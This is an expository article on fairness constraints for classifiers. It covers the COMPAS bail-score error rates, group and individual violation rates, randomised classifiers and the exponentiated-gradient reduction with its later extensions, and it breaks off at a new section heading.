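# Fairness constraints on individual violation rates in classification

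## What a fairness constraint measures, and for whom

A binary classifier is a rule that assigns one of two labels to a case based on its recorded facts. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and some American courts consult them when deciding which defendants to release before trial. A learning algorithm usually finds the rule by searching for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases with known outcomes. Minimizing the number of mistakes doesn't specify who should be affected by them. Whoever adds a fairness constraint chooses a wrong that the classifier can do to people, such as turning down a borrower who would have repaid, and limits how unevenly that wrong may be distributed.

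The best-known constraints compare the average rates of large groups, such as races or sexes. Later constraints bound how often a wrong occurs in many small subgroups, for pairs of people, or for each person. All of these constraints use a few simple rates and differ mainly in what those rates average over.

### Counting mistakes in a bail case

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend within two years. In classification terms, this prediction is the positive label, even though it is unfavorable to the defendant.

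| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rate of positive classification | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Error rate | 36.2% | 33.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The rates differ in their denominators. The rate of positive classification is the share of all defendants with a higher score, and the error rate is the share of all defendants whom the score got wrong. The false positive rate looks only at people whose true label is negative: of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher score. The false negative rate is the share of actual reoffenders whom the score marked as low risk. (Its complement, the share of true positives that the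 classifier catches, is the true positive rate.)

The two error rates are close, but the mistakes behind them are very different. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher score. The same Broward County data look much more even when measured by positive predictive value, the share of defendants with a higher score who went on to reoffend, which was 63% for black and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, report a proof that, outside trivial settings, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value all at once, so someone has to choose which rate matters.

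*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a data processing error that raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap between the groups in those rates remains. A more serious problem is that "reoffended" here means a new arrest. Chouldechova and Roth point out that arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes, and any rate that relies on true labels will reflect errors in those labels.

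### Three constraints on group rates

In lending, applicants want the positive label, which means acceptance. The rate of positive classification is therefore the acceptance rate, and a false negative harms an applicant who would have repaid by denying them the loan. Here $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, $\hat Y=1$ means that the bank accepts the applicant, and $A \in \{0,1\}$ is the applicant's group.

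Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=0]=\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=1].$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that bring in the true label. Equal opportunity asks that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, which is to say equal true positive rates:

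$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=0,\,Y=1]=\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=1,\,Y=1].$$

Equalised odds adds the same demand for people who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=0,\,Y=y]=\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=1,\,Y=y]\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

In practice each equation comes with a tolerance, an amount by which the two sides may differ before the constraint counts as broken.

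This invented example illustrates how far apart the three can be. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 50 in group 0 and 20 in group 1 would repay. The bank's treatment of group 0 stays fixed, and each later row gives one way of treating group 1 that meets the named constraint.

| | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
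| Group 0 | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Group 1, demographic parity | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group 1, equal opportunity | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% | 90% | 50% |
| Group 1, equalised odds | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26% | 90% | 10% |

In the demographic parity row, the bank selects carefully in group 0 and at random in group 1. Hardt and colleagues count this as the first of two flaws in demographic parity, both taken from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). It can happen without malice, since a bank with little data on group 1 may be unable to do better than random selection there. The second flaw is that demographic parity forbids the choices a bank with perfect foresight would make, which here means accepting 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. Equal opportunity and equalised odds always allow the perfect classifier.

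### Half of each race, half of each sex

All three constraints share a weakness, and Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show it with a toy society. Its members are black or white and male or female, in equal numbers and independently of each other. The classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women. With 400 people the acceptances look like this:

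| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

An auditor finds the same 50% rate of positive classification for black people, white people, men and women. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly for both race and sex. But no individual has a 50% chance of a positive classification; for example, a black woman's chance is 0 and a black man's is 1.

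Taking true labels into account does not help. If half the people in each of the four cells deserve acceptance, the classifier accepts 50 of the 100 deserving people of each gender and 50 of the 100 of each race. It also accepts half of the undeserving people in each of these groups, so equalised odds holds. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, give a version of this example with jail as the positive label and call the equal rates "cold comfort" to the people whom the classifier always jails.

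The group rate here is accurate, but it describes a person drawn at random from the group rather than any particular member. Chouldechova and Roth describe a constraint on this rate as a guarantee to "average" members. They also explain that such constraints remain popular because anyone with the data can check them, and a classifier can meet them without any assumption about how the data arose. Constraints on individual rates usually have to give up some of these considerable advantages.

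An obvious fix is to audit each of the four cells as a separate group, which immediately reveals the problem with this classifier. Subgroup fairness extends this to a very large, structured family of subgroups. But the average for any group with more than one member, including black women, can hide uneven treatment within the group, so only a group of one avoids the problem entirely.

### One person, one decision

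A bank with a fixed rule rejects a woman's only loan application, although she would have repaid. For a classifier $h$ and a person with features $x$ and true label $y$, the error is 1 if $h(x)\neq y$ and 0 otherwise. Because the bank makes only one decision about her, her error rate is the error on that decision, which is 1. If the bank had accepted her, it would have been 0.

The naive constraint that everyone have the same error rate is useless when one fixed classifier makes one decision about each person. Each person's error rate is then either 0 or 1, so the classifier would have to be right about everybody or wrong about everybody. This is still true if the constraint lets error rates differ by any amount less than 1.

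A fairer number based on her probability of repaying, say 0.8, would still depend on a group rate, for a group that somebody chose. *People are not coins* (2022) distinguishes probabilities based on observations of the person concerned from probabilities based on data about other people. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand identical coins once each. But nobody can rerun a 50-year-old's next ten years to see how often cancer kills them, and there are no identical people to observe instead. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that data can reveal the average outcome in a large enough reference class, but never the probability of one individual.

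A violation rate can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if something varies. Four candidates for what varies appear in the literature on fairness constraints, and a violation rate of 10% means something different under each.

- Members of a group: the bank rejects one in ten of the group's good borrowers, possibly the same ones whenever they apply.
- Random draws of the classifier: the bank uses chance in its decision, and this applicant had a one in ten chance of the wrong answer.
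- Many tasks faced by one person: of all the classification problems in which this person figures, one in ten goes wrong for them.
- Random pairs of people: in one pair out of ten, the two people's chances of acceptance differ by more than they should.

An error rate belongs to a particular person only when it is averaged over draws or tasks. The violation rate over pairs of people comes from Rothblum and Yona's *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018). They acknowledge that limiting this rate protects almost everyone from unfair treatment relative to almost everyone else, but may leave particular individuals or small groups unprotected.

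When individual error rates are averaged over tasks, the classifier does not need to be random. Kearns and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, consider internet users, who see many targeted advertisements, and pupils in cities such as New York, who apply to many schools at once. If 3 of 20 such decisions about a person are wrong, that person's error rate is 0.15, even if a fixed rule made every decision. Average individual fairness requires this rate to be nearly the same for nearly everyone. It does not help someone with a single loan application unless other decisions about that person are counted too.

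### Deciding by a draw

For her, variation has to come from the classifier. A learning algorithm chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers it may consider; Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, mention linear threshold rules, decision trees and neural networks as examples. Ordinarily the algorithm returns one member of the class $\mathcal H$. A randomised classifier $Q$ is instead a probability distribution over $\mathcal H$. To make a decision one draws a classifier $h$ from $Q$ and applies it, so a person with features $x$ gets a positive label with probability

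$$\Pr[Q(x)=1]=\sum_{h\in\mathcal H:\;h(x)=1}Q(h).$$

Suppose a bank puts weight 0.7 on the rule "accept scores of 600 and above" and weight 0.3 on "accept scores of 650 and above". An applicant with a score of 700 always gets the loan, one with 580 never does, and one with 620 gets it with probability 0.7. If the applicant with 620 would repay, their individual error rate is 0.3, and if they would default, it is 0.7. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which all the weight is on one rule, and *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) defines it the same way.

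Randomising can change everything for individuals while the group rates stand still. In the society of 400, let a fair coin choose between the original classifier and its opposite, which accepts the white men and the black women. Each person now has a chance of exactly one half. The acceptance rates by race and by sex were 50% before and are 50% now, so an auditor who looks only at those rates cannot tell a society of certainties from a society of even chances. (Once the coin has landed, of course, half the people still have a rejection.)

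*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) imposes a constraint of this kind, requiring that the algorithm never favour a worse applicant over a better one. Applied to yes-or-no labels, it implies that any two people whose true label is negative run the same risk of a false positive, with the risk taken over the classifier's random draw. This gives each of them a strong assurance, but according to the 2019 paper by Kearns and colleagues, satisfying the constraint in any non-trivial way requires strong assumptions about how true labels depend on features.

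### Two meanings of "individual fairness"

The phrase "individual fairness" most often refers to Dwork and colleagues' principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, given a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand. This differs from a constraint on individual violation rates. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), still uses Dwork and colleagues' definition. "Metric fairness" is a more exact name for the principle, because it requires that two people's chances of acceptance differ by no more than the given measure of their difference.

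A constraint on individual error rates compares decisions with true labels, which metric fairness ignores, and uses no measure of similarity. A bank that rejects every applicant satisfies metric fairness because it treats everyone alike, but its error rate on that one task is 1 for each person who would have repaid and 0 for each who would not. Error rates can also be equal when a lender treats identical people differently. If two people have the same features and the same true labels on ten tasks, a lender's random draws might produce wrong decisions for one on the first two tasks and for the other on the last two. Both then have an error rate of 0.2, but the lender has treated them differently on four tasks.

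## Group rates as linear constraints on a randomised classifier

A bank that has chosen demographic parity or equalised odds must still find a classifier that satisfies it, preferably the most accurate one. Agarwal and colleagues showed how to turn this search into a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of the unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the probabilities with which a randomised classifier chooses among deterministic classifiers. The method uses an ordinary learning algorithm as a subroutine. Later work on small subgroups and individuals reuses much of the method but constrains different averages.

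### Writing the constraints as rows

The construction starts from a list of conditional averages,

$$\mu_j(h)=\mathbb E\big[g_j(X,A,Y,h(X))\,\big|\,\mathcal E_j\big].$$

The event $\mathcal E_j$ picks out the cases to average over, such as the members of one group. The function $g_j$ assigns each of those cases a number between 0 and 1. For demographic parity and equalised odds, $g_j$ is simply the decision $h(X)$, so $\mu_j(h)$ is the acceptance rate among the cases in $\mathcal E_j$. A fairness constraint is then a set of linear inequalities

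$$M\mu(h)\le c,$$

where the matrix $M$ has one row for each inequality and one column for each average, and $c$ lists the tolerances.

Take demographic parity with two groups. The averages are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the acceptance rates in the two groups, and $\mu_*$, the acceptance rate among all applicants. Each group's rate has to equal the overall rate, and an equation is the same as two inequalities, so there are four rows:

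$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mu_0\\\mu_1\\\mu_*\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon\\\varepsilon\\\varepsilon\\\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a bank accepts 50 of 100 applicants from group 0 and 26 of 100 from group 1. Then the overall acceptance rate $\mu_*$ is 0.38. The first and last rows equal 0.12, and the middle two equal −0.12. At a tolerance of 0.05, the bank violates two of the four inequalities, the first and the last.

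Equalised odds needs the acceptance rate $\mu_{a,y}$ among members of group $a$ with true label $y$, and the rate $\mu_{*,y}$ among everyone with that label. There are eight rows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mu_{0,0}-\mu_{*,0}&\le\varepsilon, & \mu_{*,0}-\mu_{0,0}&\le\varepsilon,\\
\mu_{1,0}-\mu_{*,0}&\le\varepsilon, & \mu_{*,0}-\mu_{1,0}&\le\varepsilon,\\
\mu_{0,1}-\mu_{*,1}&\le\varepsilon, & \mu_{*,1}-\mu_{0,1}&\le\varepsilon,\\
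\mu_{1,1}-\mu_{*,1}&\le\varepsilon, & \mu_{*,1}-\mu_{1,1}&\le\varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The first four rows equalise false positive rates and the last four equalise true positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the last four. Equal error rates can also be written as linear constraints, with $g_j$ equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and so can a ceiling on any single rate. The "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, gives rows of the form $0.8\,\mu_b-\mu_a\le 0$.

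The only restriction is that $\mathcal E_j$ must not depend on the classifier. This excludes predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups, because those values are averages over the people the classifier accepts. It also excludes calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, because the classifier assigns the scores.

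### Why mixing makes the problem linear

When the event is fixed, the same people are in it whichever classifier the bank draws. The randomised classifier's rate is therefore the weighted average of the individual classifiers' rates, and the same goes for its error:

$$\operatorname{err}(Q)=\sum_{h}Q(h)\operatorname{err}(h),\qquad \mu_j(Q)=\sum_{h}Q(h)\,\mu_j(h).$$

Positive predictive value, by contrast, doesn't average evenly when a coin toss chooses between two classifiers, because the one that accepts more people counts for more. Suppose one classifier accepts 10 members of a group, of whom 9 repay, and another accepts 90, of whom 45 repay. Their predictive values are 90% and 50%. Choosing between them by coin toss leads to 50 acceptances and 27 repayments on average, so the mixture's predictive value is 54%, compared with a simple average of 70%.

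For the constraints that do fit, the bank's problem is

$$\min_Q\ \sum_h Q(h)\operatorname{err}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M\sum_h Q(h)\mu(h)\le c,\quad \sum_h Q(h)=1,\quad Q(h)\ge 0.$$

This example mixes two classifiers. The acceptance gap is the acceptance rate in group 0 minus the rate in group 1, and it must be between −0.05 and 0.05.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
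| Probability in the mixture | 37.5% | 62.5% | |
| Error | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Acceptance gap | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Within tolerance | no | no | yes |

If the bank uses classifier 1 with probability $q$ and classifier 2 otherwise, the gap is $0.30q-0.10(1-q)=0.40q-0.10$ and the error is $0.18-0.08q$. The gap stays within tolerance for $q$ between 0.125 and 0.375. Error falls as $q$ rises, so the best choice is $q=0.375$. Exact parity would need $q=0.25$ and would raise the error by one percentage point. Each classifier violates the constraint on its own, so a bank with only these two must mix them to meet it, and any single draw still uses a classifier that violates it.

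A real hypothesis class is far too large for this table. It can label $n$ people in up to $2^n$ ways, and a linear program with one unknown for each labelling is impossible to write down. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by building the mixture one classifier at a time.

### Putting a price on the gap

The first step is to replace the constraints with prices. Each constraint $k$ gets a dual weight $\lambda_k\ge 0$, and the Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the error on the training data:

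$$L(Q,\lambda)=\operatorname{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big([M\mu(Q)]_k-c_k\big).$$

In the example only the upper limit on the gap matters, so one dual weight $\lambda$ is enough, and $L=\operatorname{err}+\lambda(\text{gap}-0.05)$. At $\lambda=0$, classifier 1 has the lower $L$, at 0.10. At $\lambda=0.5$, classifier 2 has the lower $L$, at 0.105 compared with 0.225 for classifier 1. At $\lambda=0.2$ both have $L=0.15$, which is the error of the best mixture. At every other dual weight, the smallest $L$ is below 0.15.

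This is a zero-sum game in which a learner chooses $Q$ to minimise $L$ and a dual player chooses $\lambda$ to maximise it. At the equilibrium, neither can gain by switching, and the learner's choice solves the constrained problem, provided that the dual weights can be made large enough. For technical reasons, their sum is capped at a fixed bound $B$. If $B$ were 0.1 in the example, classifier 1 would still give the smaller $L$ for every permitted $\lambda$, and the gap would stay at 0.30.

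The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly. It keeps a score $\theta_k$, initially zero, for each constraint. Each round $t$ has five steps.

1. The dual player turns the scores into dual weights, $\lambda_k=B\,e^{\theta_k}/(1+\sum_{k'}e^{\theta_{k'}})$.
2. The learner finds the classifier $h_t$ that minimises $L$ at those dual weights.
3. The algorithm averages the play so far. The mixture $\hat Q_t$ puts probability $1/t$ on each of $h_1,\dots,h_t$, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the average of the dual weights.
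4. If neither player could improve on these averages by more than a chosen amount $\nu$, the algorithm stops and returns $\hat Q_t$.
5. Otherwise each score rises by a step size $\eta$ times the amount by which $h_t$ exceeds the tolerance, or falls if $h_t$ is within it.

The fifth step followed by the first is the exponentiated-gradient update. Adding to a score multiplies the corresponding exponential, so the dual weight on a constraint that the learner keeps violating grows quickly. The 1 in the denominator lets all the dual weights shrink towards zero when no constraint is violated.

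Averaging matters because the learner picks a single classifier in each round. In the example, it picks classifier 1 when the dual weight is below 0.2 and classifier 2 when it is above, so it keeps switching between them. A round with classifier 1 raises the score by $0.25\eta$, and a round with classifier 2 lowers it by $0.15\eta$. Once the score hovers around the switching point, the rises and falls must cancel out, so the learner uses classifier 1 in three rounds out of eight, or 37.5%, which is the optimal mixture.

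To decide whether to stop, the algorithm computes each player's best reply to the other's average strategy. The dual player's best reply is to put all of the weight $B$ on the most violated constraint, or to set every weight to zero if $\hat Q_t$ violates none. Finding the learner's best reply takes one more search for the classifier with the lowest penalised error. If the test succeeds and some randomised classifier satisfies the constraints, the training error of $\hat Q_t$ is within $2\nu$ of the best possible, and no constraint exceeds its tolerance by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$. With $B=100$ and $\nu=0.01$, the excess is at most about 0.01.

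### The cost-sensitive oracle

The main step is finding $h_t$. Because $L$ is a sum over people, the dual weights translate into a cost for accepting and a cost for rejecting each person in the training data. A cost-sensitive oracle then returns the classifier with the lowest total cost in the class. Suppose the two groups in the example are of equal size and the dual weight is 0.2. Accepting someone from group 0 then costs an extra $0.2/0.5=0.4$, and accepting someone from group 1 costs 0.4 less.

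| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Training label | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, would repay | 1 | 0.4 | accept | 0.6 |
| Group 0, would default | 0 | 1.4 | reject | 1.4 |
| Group 1, would repay | 1 | −0.4 | accept | 1.4 |
| Group 1, would default | 0 | 0.6 | reject | 0.6 |

The last two columns restate the costs as an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples. Each example's label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. Many standard programs accept such weights, so the method can treat the learning algorithm as a black box. If the dual weight rose above 0.5, the surcharge in group 0 would exceed 1 and the training label for repayers in that group would change to "reject". The algorithm uses group membership to compute the costs, but the classifiers it returns don't need it at decision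 time.

The theory assumes that the oracle finds the true minimum, but the 2018 experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise smoother substitutes for the number of mistakes. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, prove a version of the convergence theorem for an imperfect oracle. If every answer is within $\tau$ of the best, the remaining gain from switching grows by $\tau$. This guarantee is useful when $\tau$ is small, but the size of $\tau$ is usually unknown for a neural network.

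### How many rounds, and how much data

Agarwal and colleagues prove that with $\eta=\nu/(2\rho^2B)$ the algorithm stops after at most

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(|\mathcal K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. Here $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of constraints, and $\rho$ is the largest amount by which any single classifier can miss a tolerance in either direction. For the two constraints above, $\rho$ is at most 2. Demographic parity over $m$ groups has $2m$ rows, so the bound becomes $16B^2\log(2m+1)/\nu^2$, and for equalised odds $4m$ replaces $2m$. Moving from 2 groups to 1,000 multiplies the demographic parity bound by less than five.

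Greater precision (a smaller $\nu$) raises the bound on the number of training rounds much more than adding groups does. With two groups, $B=10$ and $\nu=0.01$, the bound is about 26 million rounds, each of which trains a classifier. This is a worst case, and the stopping test can end the run far earlier.

All of this concerns the training data, while the bank cares about future applicants. The out-of-sample theorem compares $\hat Q$ with $Q^*$, the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the constraints in the population from which the data came. For most common hypothesis classes, and with suitable settings of $B$, $\nu$ and $\eta$, it guarantees with high probability that

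$$\operatorname{err}(\hat Q)\le\operatorname{err}(Q^*)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt n}\right),\qquad [M\mu(\hat Q)]_k\le c_k+\sum_j|M_{kj}|\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n_j}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $n_j$ is the number that fall in the event $\mathcal E_j$. The accuracy guarantee depends on the size of the whole data set, but the fairness guarantee for a group depends on how many of its members are in the data. The margin is ten times as wide for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. Equalised odds also splits each group by true label, so the false positive rate can be poorly controlled even in a large group if it has few defaulters.

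The theorem also requires looser tolerances during training, by an amount that shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt{n_j}$ rate. Otherwise, chance variation in the sample could rule out the classifier the bank is looking for. With the settings that make the optimisation error as small as the statistical error, the number of rounds can grow with the square of $n$, so ten times as much data could mean a hundred times as many rounds.

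Adding more groups therefore takes little extra computation. It also adds fairly little statistical error as long as each group is large, but small groups have too little data, and no improvement to the algorithm can make up for that.

### The experiments of 2018

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, training on three quarters of each and measuring error and disparity on the rest.

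| Data | Examples | Label to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | recidivism | race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | passing the bar exam | race (black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | prestigious occupation | gender |

They ran the algorithm at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and compared it with classifiers trained for accuracy alone and with three older fairness methods. Reweighting changes the weights of training examples so that group and label are no longer statistically related. Relabelling trains a classifier, switches the labels of the people closest to its decision boundary, and retrains it. Post-processing, from Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper, keeps the trained classifier unchanged and adjusts its outputs separately for each group.

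On most of the datasets, nearly every method removed much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, where error rose most in relative terms. The reduction generally matched or beat the other methods. Relabelling often produced classifiers that were both less accurate and less fair than another method's. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs between accuracy and fairness but often left substantial disparity.

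Post-processing was the strongest competing method. Its disparities on the test data were statistically indistinguishable from zero, although its error was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similar disparity. Post-processing requires each person's group at decision time, which a lender may not be allowed to use. The reduction does not require it, but the experiments gave every method that information, so they did not test this advantage. The paper also evaluates a grid search over dual weights that returns a single deterministic classifier, and its test results were very close to those of the full algorithm.

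These results are good, but the case is easy. Three of the data sets have two large groups each, and the finest split in the study, Adult by gender and race, has four groups. The experiments measured fairness as the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate, so they do not show how the classifiers spread mistakes within a group.

### What newer methods add

The 2018 algorithm is still in everyday use. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) list it as part of both AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used fairness toolkits. They also criticise researchers for continuing to compare new methods with a small set of baselines, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and overlooking more recent advances. Claims that a new method beats the state of the art therefore deserve some caution.

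Some of the new work extends the algorithm directly. Boubekraoui and colleagues built theirs on Fairlearn's code and allow more than two labels. For demographic parity, the matrix becomes a diagonal stack of copies of the four-row block above, one for each label, so that every group receives every label at the same rate. This helps where no label is clearly the favourable one. They can also impose demographic parity and equalised odds together by stacking the rows of both. In tests on seven data sets with several labels and three with two, they report fairness improvements of up to 92%. (One of the seven rates wines, with the type of wine as the protected attribute, so it tests the optimisation more than the fairness.)

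*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) applies similar constraints to boosting, which builds a classifier from many weak ones by reweighting the examples after each round. The method moves the example weights to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. This slows convergence by an amount that depends on the size of the move, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights before and after the move.

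#### One correction step for many constraints

Retraining a classifier dozens of times is wasteful if the bank already has a good model. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, keep the model and correct its outputs. They treat the probability of giving each person each label as the unknown, which again makes the problem linear, and add a small reward for randomness to smooth it. The solution then has an explicit form:

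$$\pi(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\beta\big[\ell(x,a)+\textstyle\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(x,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\ell(x,a)$ is the estimated chance that label $a$ is wrong for a person with features $x$, and $c_j(x,a)$ is what that decision contributes to constraint $j$. Given the estimates of $\ell$ and $c_j$, the only unknowns are the dual weights, one for each constraint. We can find them using a stream of people's features, without labels.

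The same formula covers demographic parity, equalised odds, a limit on how often the system may decline to decide, and a limit on how often it may disagree with the previous system. A bank can combine these as long as some classifier satisfies them all. The expected violation is at most an estimation error plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ with the number $T$ of unlabelled cases. For demographic parity, if the bank knows each applicant's group, the estimation error is only the error in estimating the groups' shares of the population, which are easy to measure. Equalised odds depends on true labels that the bank has to predict, so a poor base model weakens the fairness guarantee as well as the accuracy.

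Under the theory, $\beta$ should be large, so for most people one label gets nearly all the probability. Chzhen and colleagues therefore argue that the randomness is not very restrictive in practice.

#### Bringing predictive parity back in

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, found a way around the restriction that keeps predictive parity out of the linear form. A group's positive predictive value is a ratio $U/V$, where $V$ is the share of the group that the classifier accepts and $U$ is the share that it accepts and that has a positive true label. Both are linear in the group's true and false positive rates. The ratios of all groups lie within $\delta$ of each other exactly when they all lie within $\delta/2$ of some centre $q$. For a fixed $q$ this means

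$$U-\big(q+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big)V\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad\big(q-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big)V-U\le 0,$$

which is linear again. Their method tries a grid of values for $q$, solves a linear program for each, and keeps the best. It then adjusts an existing classifier by randomisation until each group reaches the target rates, so it needs to know everyone's group.

The experiment imposed demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity at once, with a tolerance of 0.05. The table compares the results with those of an earlier post-processing method that enforces only demographic parity. ACSIncome is an income prediction task built from US census data, here with five groups. All figures are averages over 50 random runs.

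| | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 68% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity only | 67% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, all four | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ACSIncome, no constraint | 79% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity only | 78% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
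| ACSIncome, all four | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone lowers accuracy by about one point but widens the gap in predictive value on both data sets. Controlling all four gaps lowers accuracy by seven points on one data set and ten on the other. An oracle tuned on the test data did hardly better, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the criteria and the base model than from the search. The predictive value gap also averaged 0.07, above the tolerance of 0.05, but Jiang and Dobriban count the constraint as satisfied because the gap is within two standard deviations of the tolerance.

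Constraining some rates can also widen the gap between groups in a rate left unconstrained. Among people with a negative prediction, the share whose true label is positive differed between groups by 0.03 on COMPAS before the intervention and by 0.15 after it. Constraining this rate on ACSIncome, together with predictive parity and equal opportunity, reduced accuracy from 78% to 57% even at the looser tolerance of 0.10. Jiang and Dobriban note that exact equality on enough of these rates at once is impossible except in special cases, and the ACSIncome result gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost when equality is only approximate.

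#### Neural networks and private data

Neural networks are trained using gradients, but a rate provides no useful gradient because a tiny change in the network usually leaves every decision, and hence every rate, unchanged. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) therefore constrain the difference between groups in average loss, the smooth quantity that training minimises, although equal losses don't guarantee equal error rates. They found no standard method for constrained training of this kind, and no algorithm with guarantees for the general problem.

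Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, add differential privacy as a further requirement. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. The usual method is to cap each person's influence on the gradient and then add random noise. A group rate makes this difficult because the effect of one person's record on the rate depends on everyone else in the group.

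They solve this by counting how many members of each group receive each label in each batch of training data, and adding noise to those counts. The private counts supply all the information about the constraints that training needs, both to update the dual weights and to split the penalty into one term per person. The counts use the network's label probabilities instead of its final decisions, which restores the gradient. The theorem is correspondingly weaker than the one from 2018. It guarantees only that training reaches a point where small changes bring little improvement, which may not be the best classifier.

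On a set of celebrity photographs, a network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy with a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points at $\epsilon=1$. Without privacy it reached 95% accuracy. The method also handled demographic parity across 18 groups in US employment data. On smaller problems it was sometimes nearly as accurate as non-private training, but the cap on individual influence can interfere with the constraints. When Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero on the Adult data, a tight cap prevented training from reaching it, even with no noise.

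They leave individual fairness to future work and write that it cannot be expressed as a rate constraint. Algebraically, this seems too strong. Their definition allows each person in the data to be a group of one, so the difference between two people's chances of acceptance is a difference between two rates. The obstacle is privacy, because noise large enough to hide one person's record would swamp a count that contains only that person.

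## Smaller groups, down to a single person

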